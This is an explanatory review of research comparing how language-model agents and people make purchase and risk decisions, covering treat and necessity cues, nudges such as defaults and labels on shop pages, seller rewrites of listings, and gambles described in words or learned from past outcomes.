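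The researchers tested 12 models. Five were large models from 2026: DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Plus, GPT 5.4 and GLM 5.2. The other seven were smaller open models from 2025, in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

### Purchases shifted as the theory predicts, but weights mostly did not

All 12 models chose the premium product more often after treat cues than after necessity cues, on average more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect, with a premium share 248% higher in the treat version, and the payment cue had the smallest, with a share 36% higher. Without any cue, the models' choices were much closer to those after treat cues than to those after necessity cues. Most of the gap therefore came from necessity cues, which weakened the models' usual tendency to recommend the premium product.

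Some of this shift is good advice. Every question ended by asking which option the shopper should choose, so the models were acting as advisers. The theory is about settings that reveal nothing new about what the shopper wants, and Sun and colleagues say their cues never mention price. But a shopper who wants a replacement "without overpaying" has mentioned price, and a sensible adviser would suggest the cheaper knife. Sun and colleagues also raise the possibility that models use the context to infer what a user prefers.

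The sensitivity test covered ten models and five pairs of cues, or 50 combinations. In 26% of them, the treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts. In 12%, both effects were reversed, and in the remaining 62% only one sensitivity moved in the predicted direction. If each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random, about 25% of combinations would have matched the theory. The shop cue produced the predicted pattern in six of the ten models, and the reason-for-shopping cue in none. No model showed the pattern for all five pairs of cues.

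Every model responded negatively to price and positively to quality after both kinds of cue, so the choices were not haphazard. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the premium share by 15 percentage points, and doubling the corresponding ratio of quality scores raised it by 44 points. The two figures aren't comparable, because quality is scored on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and doubling a score has no fixed meaning.

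In the 62% of combinations where both sensitivities rose or fell together, the trade-off between them may not have changed. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that in statistical models of choice, multiplying every sensitivity by the same factor doesn't change what a person would pay for quality. If a cue doubles both of the jam shopper's weights, from 0.2 and 1 to 0.4 and 2, the premium jar's lead grows from 2 to 4. In a standard choice model, this raises its chance of being bought from 88% to 98%, but a point of quality is still worth 20 cents to the shopper.

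A shopper can become more sensitive to price and still become willing to pay more for quality. For example, a shopper whose weight on quality rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and whose weight on price rises from 1 to 1.2 switches to the premium jar. Sun and colleagues adjusted for some models giving more extreme scores than others, but not separately for each cue. The 26% is therefore a fair count of how often models followed the theory in full, but it probably understates how often a treat cue made them willing to pay more for quality.

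### Ambiguous purchases and borrowed context

The evidence better supported the theory's earlier step, in which the shopper decides what kind of purchase this is. If a model sorts purchases into categories, a cue should matter most when the category is unclear. The researchers had GPT 5.4 rate how much of a treat each product was. Cues had the largest effect for products rated in the middle, and less effect for obvious necessities such as dish soap and obvious treats such as watercolour paints.

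Cues also had a larger effect when a model had only a slight preference without them. This pattern held in both purchase rates and the models' underlying scores. The scores are stronger evidence because a push of fixed size would change them equally for every pair, whereas it would change purchase rates more when the decision was close.

Another test imitated past experience by having the seven smaller models read eight shopping questions about other products, without answers, before an uncued question. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight questions contained necessity cues, and 74% when all eight contained treat cues. The theory predicts this difference because recent experience makes a category easier to use. But an adviser who had just read eight messages from someone in the mood for treats might also recommend the premium product, without any memory of past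 purchases. The results are therefore consistent with categorisation but do not rule out other explanations.

### Model size and written reasoning

Bordalo and colleagues attribute the effects of context partly to people's limited attention. If language models had a similar limit, context should affect more capable models less. In the Qwen 3 family, the two largest models were less affected than the two smallest. In the Gemma 3 family, however, the 27-billion-parameter model was about three times as sensitive to context as the 4-billion-parameter one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also more affected than the largest Qwen 3 model, but they were trained differently and ran with reasoning switched on, so size may not be the cause.

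Sun and colleagues reran the four Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on. Cues affected purchases at least as much as they had without it, and significantly more in two of the models. After the focus cue, which is close to an instruction about what to attend to, all four models showed the change in both sensitivities that the theory predicts, but only when they reasoned. Reasoning had inconsistent effects with the other cues.

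The 26% figure has limited application to working agents because all ten models behind it answered without writing any reasoning first, whereas many agents run on reasoning models. The researchers left GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the sensitivity test because those services do not reveal the scores behind an answer. Later work could fill this gap with a rougher estimate based on choices alone, as the study of hotel bookings below shows.

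### The missing human participants

No people answered the 140,000 questions, so the human side of the comparison comes from the theory and earlier studies that used different tasks. The justification cue, for example, draws on *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* (Okada, 2005). Okada found that people tend to rate a pleasurable product more highly when they see it alone, but to choose a practical one when they see both. People were also willing to spend more time on pleasurable purchases and more money on practical ones. Those experiments compared different kinds of product and did not measure sensitivity to price and quality separately. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 2003 study as evidence that people are less sensitive to price when they regard a purchase as a pleasure, which supports half of the predicted pattern.

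If people given these exact cues also changed only one of the two sensitivities, the models would resemble them, and the theory would be wrong about people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds to the extent that the theory describes people accurately.

Gui and Toubia (2023) compare purchase decisions by people and a model in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. In the 2025 version of the paper, 991 people in the United States and GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, decided whether to buy 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual amount. As the price rose, people bought less, while the model's purchases first rose and then fell. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in the price it had last paid, it gave higher figures when the current price was higher, so changing one price had also changed its assumptions about others.

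Sun and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing both products and both prices together. A model could still take a higher price as a sign of quality that the description leaves out. Buecheler and colleagues note this possibility in their own side-by-side design. If treat cues strengthen that assumption, the price sweep measures both the weight a model gives to price and the quality it infers from price.

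The quality scores are a smaller worry. Claude wrote the descriptions and GPT 5.4 rated them. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.96, but both could differ from human judgement. The interaction term compares the same products after two cues, so consistently overstating or understating the differences in quality would change the term's size but not its sign. The sign would be in doubt only if people ranked the products differently.

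### Weights measured against hotel guests

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and people value the features of a hotel room. The researchers gave models 240 choices between two rooms and estimated what each feature was worth to them in Hong Kong dollars. The human figures come from a 2015 study of a hotel in Hong Kong.

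| Feature | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | GPT-4o (2024) | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

All three models gave less weight than people did to the view and more to club access and cancellation. Wording accounts for part of the difference. When the researchers cut the description of the club's breakfast and cocktails, Llama's figure for club access fell from 1,874 to 864.

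Context changed the models' weights in the same direction as people's, but by far more. In the human study, business travellers valued club access at 513 and leisure travellers at 411. GPT-4o's figure was 12,730 for a business traveller whose company paid for everything and 160 for a student on a tight budget. These descriptions state what the traveller wants, and the largest figures should not be read as literal amounts because they come from dividing by a price weight close to zero. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) reports a similar dependence on instructions. Models choosing from pictures of shelves bought less of a product as its price rose when told to shop on a budget. Without a budget, they chose based on the product, even though they could read the prices.

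The hotel figures support the view that models and people weigh features differently, without relying on Bordalo and colleagues' theory. The shopping experiment shows, at least for models that answer without reasoning, that a cue that reliably changes what a model buys does not reliably change both weights in the way the theory describes. This finding holds up because the experiment compares each model's behaviour after different cues. To show that people and models have different decision mechanisms, researchers would also need to ask people the same questions and intervene on the models' internal activity. Someone who sees an agent switch to premium products after a mention of a treat cannot assume that it will also accept higher prices.

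## Defaults, suggestions and other nudges

Cues that a purchase is a treat or a necessity give a model some information about what a shopper wants. Many other features of a shop page give no such information but still affect what people buy. A nudge is a change in how a page presents its options that alters choices without removing any option or changing its value. Examples include ticking one option in advance and putting one product at the top of the list.

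Psychologists know a good deal about how people respond to nudges, so researchers can check whether agents respond to the same ones, as strongly and under the same conditions. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) did this in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, using a game in which players lose points for looking at information before choosing, so they could compare how agents and people searched as well as what they chose.

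### A game in which information costs points

The player sees a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket. The table shows how many points each prize is worth but hides how many of them each basket holds, which can be anything from 0 to 10. The player can uncover cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket:

score = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … − cost of the uncovered cells

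Here p is the value of a prize and b is the number of those prizes in the chosen basket. Suppose the five prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. A basket with 6, 4, 5, 7 and 5 of them, in that order, is worth 182, and a player who uncovered two cells before choosing it scores 178. It makes sense to start with the 17-point row, since one extra prize there is worth as much as 17 extra prizes in the first row. The prize values always add up to 30, so a player who picks blindly averages about 150 points. A player who balances searching and choosing as well as possible earns about 184.

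The researchers turned the game into text and gave it to 14 models released between 2023 and 2025. They compared the models' results with those of people who had played the same game in earlier experiments. Each model played at least 300 rounds per nudge with each of three sets of instructions: the rules alone, the rules with a request to think step by step, and the rules with 12 examples of human play.

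### Four ways to influence the player

The first nudge was a default. Before the search began, the game offered the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what they were worth, and the player could accept or decline. People chose that basket 51% of the time when the game made no offer and 88% when it did. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini 99% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 94% of the time.

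The second nudge suggested a basket at random and uncovered one of its best cells for free. Early suggestions came at the start of a round, while late ones added a new basket after the player had picked one. A player who accepted every suggestion would average about 150 points, no better than picking blindly. People accepted 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones. Many models accepted between 42% and 77% of late suggestions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% and o3 Mini only 7%. Cherep and colleagues regard differences between early and late acceptance rates as a flaw because timing does not change what a random basket is worth. Some drop is reasonable, though, because a player who has already searched has a better basket to compare with the suggested one.

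The third deducted 1 point instead of 3 for each cell viewed in one row. This changes the incentives, so it is not a nudge in the strict sense. People looked in that row first 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize, and 57% when it didn't. Starting there can be right even when another prize is worth slightly more, but Gemini 1.5 Pro started there every time, so it wasn't weighing the smaller deduction against the values of the prizes.

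| Player | Chose the default | Took an early suggestion | Looked first in the cheap row when another was worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 35% | 57% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | more than people | 83% |
| o3 Mini (2025) | 100% | more than people | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini (2025) | 99% | more than people | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | similar | similar | 86% |
| o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) | similar | similar | similar |

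"Similar" means that the difference from people was small enough to be due to chance.

The fourth nudge uncovered six cells before play began, three of them at random. Depending on the version, the other three were also random, had the most extreme values, or were chosen by a resource-rational model of human players, which calculated the cells that would help a person most. The nudge recommended nothing, so players could gain only by using the values it revealed. People's scores rose from 163 to 170 to 175 across the three versions. Ten of the 14 models also improved at each step, including GPT-5, which went from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138. The ten models may still search differently from people, because good information helps any player who uses it.

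### How much information the models bought

Nearly every model uncovered a different number of cells than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually picked a basket without uncovering anything, while GPT-4o Mini often paid to uncover whole rows or columns. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the leftmost columns or diagonals, which have no special value in the game.

A model that made the same choices as people could still reach them differently. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study with eight models, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro ended up with the default basket about 90% of the time, close to the human rate. But unless it had seen examples of human play, it always declined the offer first, then went through the game and often came back to the basket it had turned down.

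Asking the models to think step by step barely changed how they searched. Showing them examples of human play helped some of them. With examples, the number of cells GPT-4o uncovered in the suggestion game was statistically indistinguishable from people's. The models remained oversensitive to nudges with either prompt.

The reasoning that developers train into models made a bigger difference. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimum reasoning setting. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took it less often than people did. In the default game, running GPT-5 at low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as at the minimum setting, and medium effort cost about 100 times as much.

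### When accepting a default is sensible

An agent that always accepts a default may be saving itself the effort of searching. The economists Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell point out that when choosing takes effort, the default changes the options themselves, because every other option requires that effort. An agent that takes this effort into account is not making a mistake.

The scores in the basket game support the objection. In the 2025 version of the study, the four models that always took the default averaged about 179.5 points, while people averaged 174.9, a difference that chance could explain. Without a default, GPT-5 scored 167, the highest of any model in the later study, so searching would have been worse than accepting the default. People accepted the default equally often whether or not it was the best basket, so they weren't more discerning than the models.

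The same defence does not work for random suggestions. Most models scored between 137 and 166 points when the game made suggestions, while people scored at least 171. Some of those models also scored poorly without suggestions, so the suggestions were not the only cause. But o3 Mini and GPT-4o Mini followed cues regardless of their value, accepting every default and taking early suggestions far more often than people did.

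A success score can hide this. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points, less than it would have earned by picking blindly, because it spent so much on information. With a default, it scored slightly above people. An evaluator who saw only the score with the default would conclude that it played well. Evaluators can catch this mistake by changing one feature of the environment, here the default, and comparing the results.

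### Altering real shop pages

ABxLab, the software that Cherep, Ma and colleagues used in the headphone example, applies this method to shopping. It tested 17 agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent chose between two products of the same type with similar prices and ratings. ABxLab added one of ten sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!", to the first product's page, the second product's page or neither. With 50 pairs of products, that made 1,500 combinations. As a human baseline, 30 people made 50 choices each.

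The researchers then repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had the same rating, and again with pairs that had the same rating and price. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
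| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| People | 5 | 9 | not tested | 10 | not tested |

GPT-5 and o3 relied mainly on the rating. When ratings were equal they relied on price, and when prices were equal too, the added sentence had a large effect. This looks like the take-the-best heuristic. Claude Sonnet 4 fits the heuristic less well, because the added sentence affected its choices even when ratings or prices differed.

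An agent that added up weighted attributes would also pay more attention to minor ones when the major ones were equal, so Cherep and colleagues looked at the size of the differences too. If an agent weighs price against quality, a large discount should count for much more than a small one. But once one product was clearly cheaper, further price cuts had little effect. This is closer to following a rule about which product is cheaper than to trading price off against quality. A score for completing the purchase could not reveal this pattern, because an agent succeeds whenever it puts a product in the cart.

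When ratings and prices were equal, 13 of the 17 agents also favoured one product because of viewing order, usually the one they viewed second. The buyer loses little if viewing order settles a true tie. GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for the first product is more worrying, because it also overrode ratings and prices.

The human figures need some caution. Among people, only the added sentences had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero, and most of it came from one that called the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. That sentence was also the most effective with agents. People's tastes also vary much more than repeated runs of a single model do. If one shopper always buys the higher-rated product and another always buys the cheaper one, each follows a strict rule, but the average effect of ratings across the two is only moderate. Part of the gap between 5 points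 and 62 may therefore come from differences among people rather than from individuals following looser rules than agents do.

Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a sentence about the user. The agents almost stopped responding to expert recommendations if told that the user distrusted such advice, but followed them nearly every time, largely ignoring price and rating, if told that the user valued it highly. They acted on the stated preference even when that meant accepting a product that was much worse in other respects.

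### Whether newer models resist nudges

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models, most of them from 2026, in a simulated grocery shop. The agent had to buy one of two products in each of six categories. In some runs the shop had already selected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product received the nudge, so an agent that ignored it would choose the nudged product about half the time.

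*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) then ran a slightly altered version with three "decision models": Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. A decision model gives each available action a probability, without writing any text, and the harness carries out the most probable action. The models completed the shopping task in about six seconds, for about a tenth of a cent.

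| Agents | Chose the preselected product | Chose the labelled product |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, reasoning off | 92% | 96% |
| Six language models, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| Three decision models | 97.5% to 99.9% | 75% to 96% |

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges an agent is susceptible to but does not remove its susceptibility. They also report that the agents responded more strongly than the people in the original experiment. But the change may be sensible. A careful shopper would also pay less attention to whether a product is preselected and more to a satisfaction label, because a preselected product is not obviously better, while the label is relevant to quality if it is true. However, the agent had no way to check the label.

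The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning but 48% with high reasoning, which means the default no longer had an effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time in both settings. GPT-5.4-mini chose it more often with reasoning (99%) than without (91%).

Newer models are therefore not reliably less affected by nudges. The strongest reasoning models of 2025 responded to most nudges in the basket game about as much as people did, but in that game they could pay to find out what a basket held. In the grocery shop, agents saw a picture and a short description of each product, so they had little evidence to weigh against the nudge. Users who choose a cheap model or reduce its reasoning to save money may also get an agent that is easier to steer.

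### What sellers can do with a page

In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep says that people often confuse nudges with attacks. Developers may be able to detect and remove malicious instructions hidden in a page, but ordinary pages will always contain nudges. Cherep adds that third parties could use these nudges to influence the agents people delegate to.

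Allouah and colleagues tested how much a seller could gain by giving an AI agent data on competitors' sales and having it rewrite a product description. In a quarter of the experiments, one rewrite produced a statistically significant increase in the product's market share. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Cherep and colleagues report that plausible-looking edits to images can also consistently shift the choices of models that process images, and that the edits work on people too.

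Sellers may already be adapting their listings to AI agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* analysed more than six million Etsy listings and measured how much information in each one a machine could use to select products. After the release of ChatGPT, this amount rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. Generic rewriting by a language model had a far smaller effect, so the rise probably didn't come only from sellers using chatbots to write. The timing alone does not show that sellers meant to influence agents.

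This kind of influence is more valuable because agents vary little. A label that sways one shopper in ten brings a seller a modest gain, but one that sways a popular model could affect nearly everyone who uses it to shop.

Users can only partly protect themselves. An agent told that the user has a tight budget looks for low prices but may neglect quality. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference, and position still mattered when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Halimeh and colleagues propose that agents check important actions against the user's criteria before carrying them out, and that shops mark defaults and badges in a form that agents can recognise. Neither proposal has been tested yet. Until one has, a buyer who cares about a purchase should ask to see the rejected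 products too, because an agent's pick looks the same whether it compared the options or followed a label.

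## Gambles described in words and gambles learned from experience

The pages in the nudge experiments listed each product's price and buyer ratings. Many decisions also involve chance, such as whether to make an investment that could lose money. The chooser may read the odds in a description or have to learn them from past outcomes. People treat rare events differently in the two situations, so a model that decides as people do should show the same difference.

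### Two ways to learn the odds

A gamble that pays $1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $10 has an average loss of 10 cents a play (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1). Prospect theory predicts that people who read these odds will give the 10% chance of losing more than 10% weight, which makes the gamble look worse than it is. People who play repeatedly without a description tend to behave as if they gave the rare loss less than 10% weight. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

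Limited experience explains part of it. A run of ten plays contains no loss 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and someone who has never seen the loss has little reason to fear it. People also underweight rare events after seeing many outcomes, apparently because they rely on only a few at a time. Someone who judges the gamble by five past plays will find no loss among them 59% of the time. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) attributes this reliance on small samples to people searching for patterns in the sequence of outcomes, even when there are none.

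### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States.

| Gamble A | Gamble B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

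Each pair of gambles also appeared as losses. One version of the question stated the odds, and the other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The "DH" in the title stands for description and history, because the models read past outcomes instead of playing the gambles themselves. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation, for a total of 324 questions per model.

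The researchers compared the models with the human baseline and with a rational benchmark, a payoff maximiser that always chooses the option with the higher average payoff. Their main measure was the correlation between two choosers' answers across all the questions. Three reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser. Four conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat) had correlations below 0.5 with it, and people had a correlation of 0.14.

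Neither the reasoning models nor the conversational models were much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest match, with a correlation of 0.42. The reasoning models gave nearly the same answers regardless of which gamble came first or whether the question concerned gains or losses. The conversational models were more sensitive to both than people were. They therefore departed from the rational benchmark, but often in ways that people did not.

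The researchers chose gambles likely to expose the difference, so the figure of 0.14 does not mean that people generally ignore average payoffs. In the second pair, a payoff maximiser takes the 80% gamble when the amounts are gains and the certain $3,500 when they are losses. Prospect theory predicts the opposite choice in both cases. With only three pairs, a few such reversals have a large effect on the correlation.

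All seven of these models chose more like people and less like the payoff maximiser when given histories instead of stated odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. People's own choices, by contrast, were closer to the payoff maximiser's when they read histories.

Training for mathematical reasoning appears to separate reasoning models from conversational ones. The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Two other families of open models showed the same difference. Prompts had less predictable effects. Asking for a one-sentence explanation shifted most conversational models' choices towards the option with the higher average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often partly reversed this shift.

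Ge and colleagues also fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices. Both fitted about equally well but led to different descriptions of people. In one version, people severely distorted the stated probabilities, with a γ of 0.13. In the other, their γ was 0.79, close to that of most AI models, but they differed from the models because their choices between losses looked almost random. People may have disagreed with each other rather than guessed, since the researchers pooled all 360 participants and a group that splits evenly looks the same as one person guessing. The fitted values therefore don't show which process people used.

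### Preferences and beliefs

A risky choice depends on how much the chooser values each outcome and how likely they think it is. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested these separately with 16 questions from psychology. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to loss, unknown odds and delay, and ten were about beliefs, including the gambler's fallacy, in which people think tails is "due" after a run of heads. They asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 each question 100 times.

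One preference question has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the certain option leaves the model with $1,500, and the coin flip leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000. An agent that maximizes expected utility would therefore make the same choice both times, but most people take the certain gain in the first part and gamble to avoid the loss in the second.

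Bini and colleagues called an answer human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common human answer. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the certain option both times in every run. The researchers counted only taking the certain option twice as rational. This standard is stricter than expected utility theory, which also allows someone who likes risk to choose the coin flip twice.

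| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Each of these was the large, advanced model in its family. Bini and colleagues compared them with older models and with smaller models of the same generation. The next table gives the differences in percentage points.

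| Comparison | Rational preferences | Human-like preferences | Rational beliefs | Human-like beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced against older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large against small | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

Only the +22 could be due to chance. As models advanced, their answers about probability became more accurate and their preferences became more like people's. The first result is easier to understand, because questions about probability have correct answers and more capable models find them more often. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback explains the result for preferences, but they did not test this.

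The trend in preferences may not have lasted. The newest of these models are from 2024, and the 2025 reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested hardly distinguished between gains and losses. Any claim that models are becoming more human in their attitude to risk should include the date and type of model.

Bini and colleagues also gave the models forecasting problems with newly generated data. Each value in a series was ρ times the previous value plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10, but someone who thinks ρ is 0.6 predicts 30. People tend to overestimate ρ, and so did the smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash). GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead but overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead. Giving them the formula behind the series made their one-step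 forecasts worse, whereas the formula had made no difference to people.

In another task, the models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. People invest more when a chart's most eye-catching movements are gains. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models were closer to this pattern, but estimate that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still invested slightly less when shown these charts.

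### The St. Petersburg game

A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and on toss n it pays $2ⁿ. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible payoff adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value:

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Someone who cared only about the average payoff would give up any sum to play. People usually offer a few dollars.

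The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. If utility is the logarithm of the payoff, the expected utility is:

Σ (1/2ⁿ) × ln 2ⁿ = ln 2 × Σ n/2ⁿ = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

The game is then worth the same as a guaranteed $4. This calculation ignores the player's other money. If utility is the logarithm of the player's total wealth, someone with $100 should pay up to about $8, and someone with $10,000 up to about $14.

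In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the game to check whether human-like bids have human-like reasons. They use the word "mechanism", but their evidence is how bids respond to changes in the game, which bears on process resemblance. They tested 28 models released between December 2024 and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to answer with a single number, and most had reasoning switched off.

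In the original game, 26 of the 28 models made finite bids, with a median of $10. By that measure, they looked like cautious people. Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways. Both those bids and the results below come from models run at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

| Change | What counted as human-like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | a lower bid than in the original game | most models bid exactly $21 |
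| 100 plays, with $10,000 to spend | a higher bid per play, but below $100 | 13 models bid the full $100 per play |
| $100 or $10,000 in hand | a modest rise with wealth | 5 models did this, while 13 bid at or near the limit of their money |
| A low-, middle- or high-paid job | bids that rise with pay | 6 models did this, while 22 made flat or inconsistent bids |

The expected value of the shortened game is $21. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1 to the expected value, and the $2²⁰ paid to a player who never gets heads adds another $1. Huang and colleagues call such bids "computationally rational", and 26 models fell into that category.

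The label is too generous, because the median bid rose from $10 to $21 when the game was shortened. The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so a consistent chooser would not offer more for it. The models probably reported the average payoff when it was finite and gave a modest, conventional number when it was not. Bidding a whole $10,000 is also far from rational for someone with logarithmic utility, who would bid at most about $14.

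The human-like categories have problems too. Huang and colleagues took them from earlier research, and no one played these exact variants. A person who offered $10 for both the original and the shortened game would fail the test, because the rule requires a lower bid for the shortened one. Bids that rise modestly with wealth count as human-like, but someone maximizing logarithmic utility would also bid that way. The counts of human-like models are therefore rough, but the jump to $21 is strong evidence that the original bids did not come from a stable attitude to risk.

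Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt had a limited effect. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, the number of human-like results rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, while 73 results stayed in the same category. Training models to follow instructions lowered bids in 25 of 48 comparisons but made only 10 of 42 response patterns more human-like.

### Whether models repeat the textbook

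Contamination could explain some of the resemblance to people, because Bini and colleagues mostly used the original questions, which the models may have seen in training. Three of their models gave the famous pair of answers about the $1,000 and $2,000 in every run, while most people, but not all, answer that way.

Bini and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. Telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. On three questions about prospect theory, the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the rational-investor instruction alone, this lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points and raised the human-like share by 20. The researchers attribute the decline to too much information. Another possible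 explanation is that text about a bias prompts a model to reproduce it.

Ge and colleagues altered their gambles to limit memorisation, but only slightly. Their first pair is a problem from the 1979 paper with the payoffs divided by 25. Their second replaces that paper's choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000. A model could easily recognise either one. But the models' answers correlated only weakly with people's, so they can't just have been repeating the human results.

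The St. Petersburg variants fit the contamination explanation better. Low bids are a well-known part of the puzzle, and they disappeared when the researchers limited the number of tosses. However, that limit also made the average payoff finite and easy to calculate, which could have changed the bids by itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same models a famous problem and an unfamiliar version with exactly the same structure, which none of these three studies did.

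### Default attitudes to risk

People who ask an agent to invest their savings may not say how much risk they will accept, so the agent needs a default. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured this default in 12 models available in June 2026. Each model chose between two investments and answered with only a letter. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation, or typical variation, of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

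Before a model answers, its network gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this conversion has the same form as the formula Allouah and colleagues fitted to their shopping agents' purchases, with the score divided by the temperature in place of utility. Economists must infer a person's utility from many choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

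The analysis assumes that an investment's value is V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. In the example, R is 0.0125 for A and 0.0544 for B. B's expected return is 0.07 higher than A's and its R is 0.0419 higher, so the model should choose B if its β is below 0.07 / 0.0419, or about 1.67, and A if it is higher.

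All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so the same savings could end up in different investments depending on which company's model made the choice. The models' rankings were largely internally consistent. They almost always preferred investments with higher returns and less risk, and a model that preferred A to B and B to C nearly always preferred A to C.

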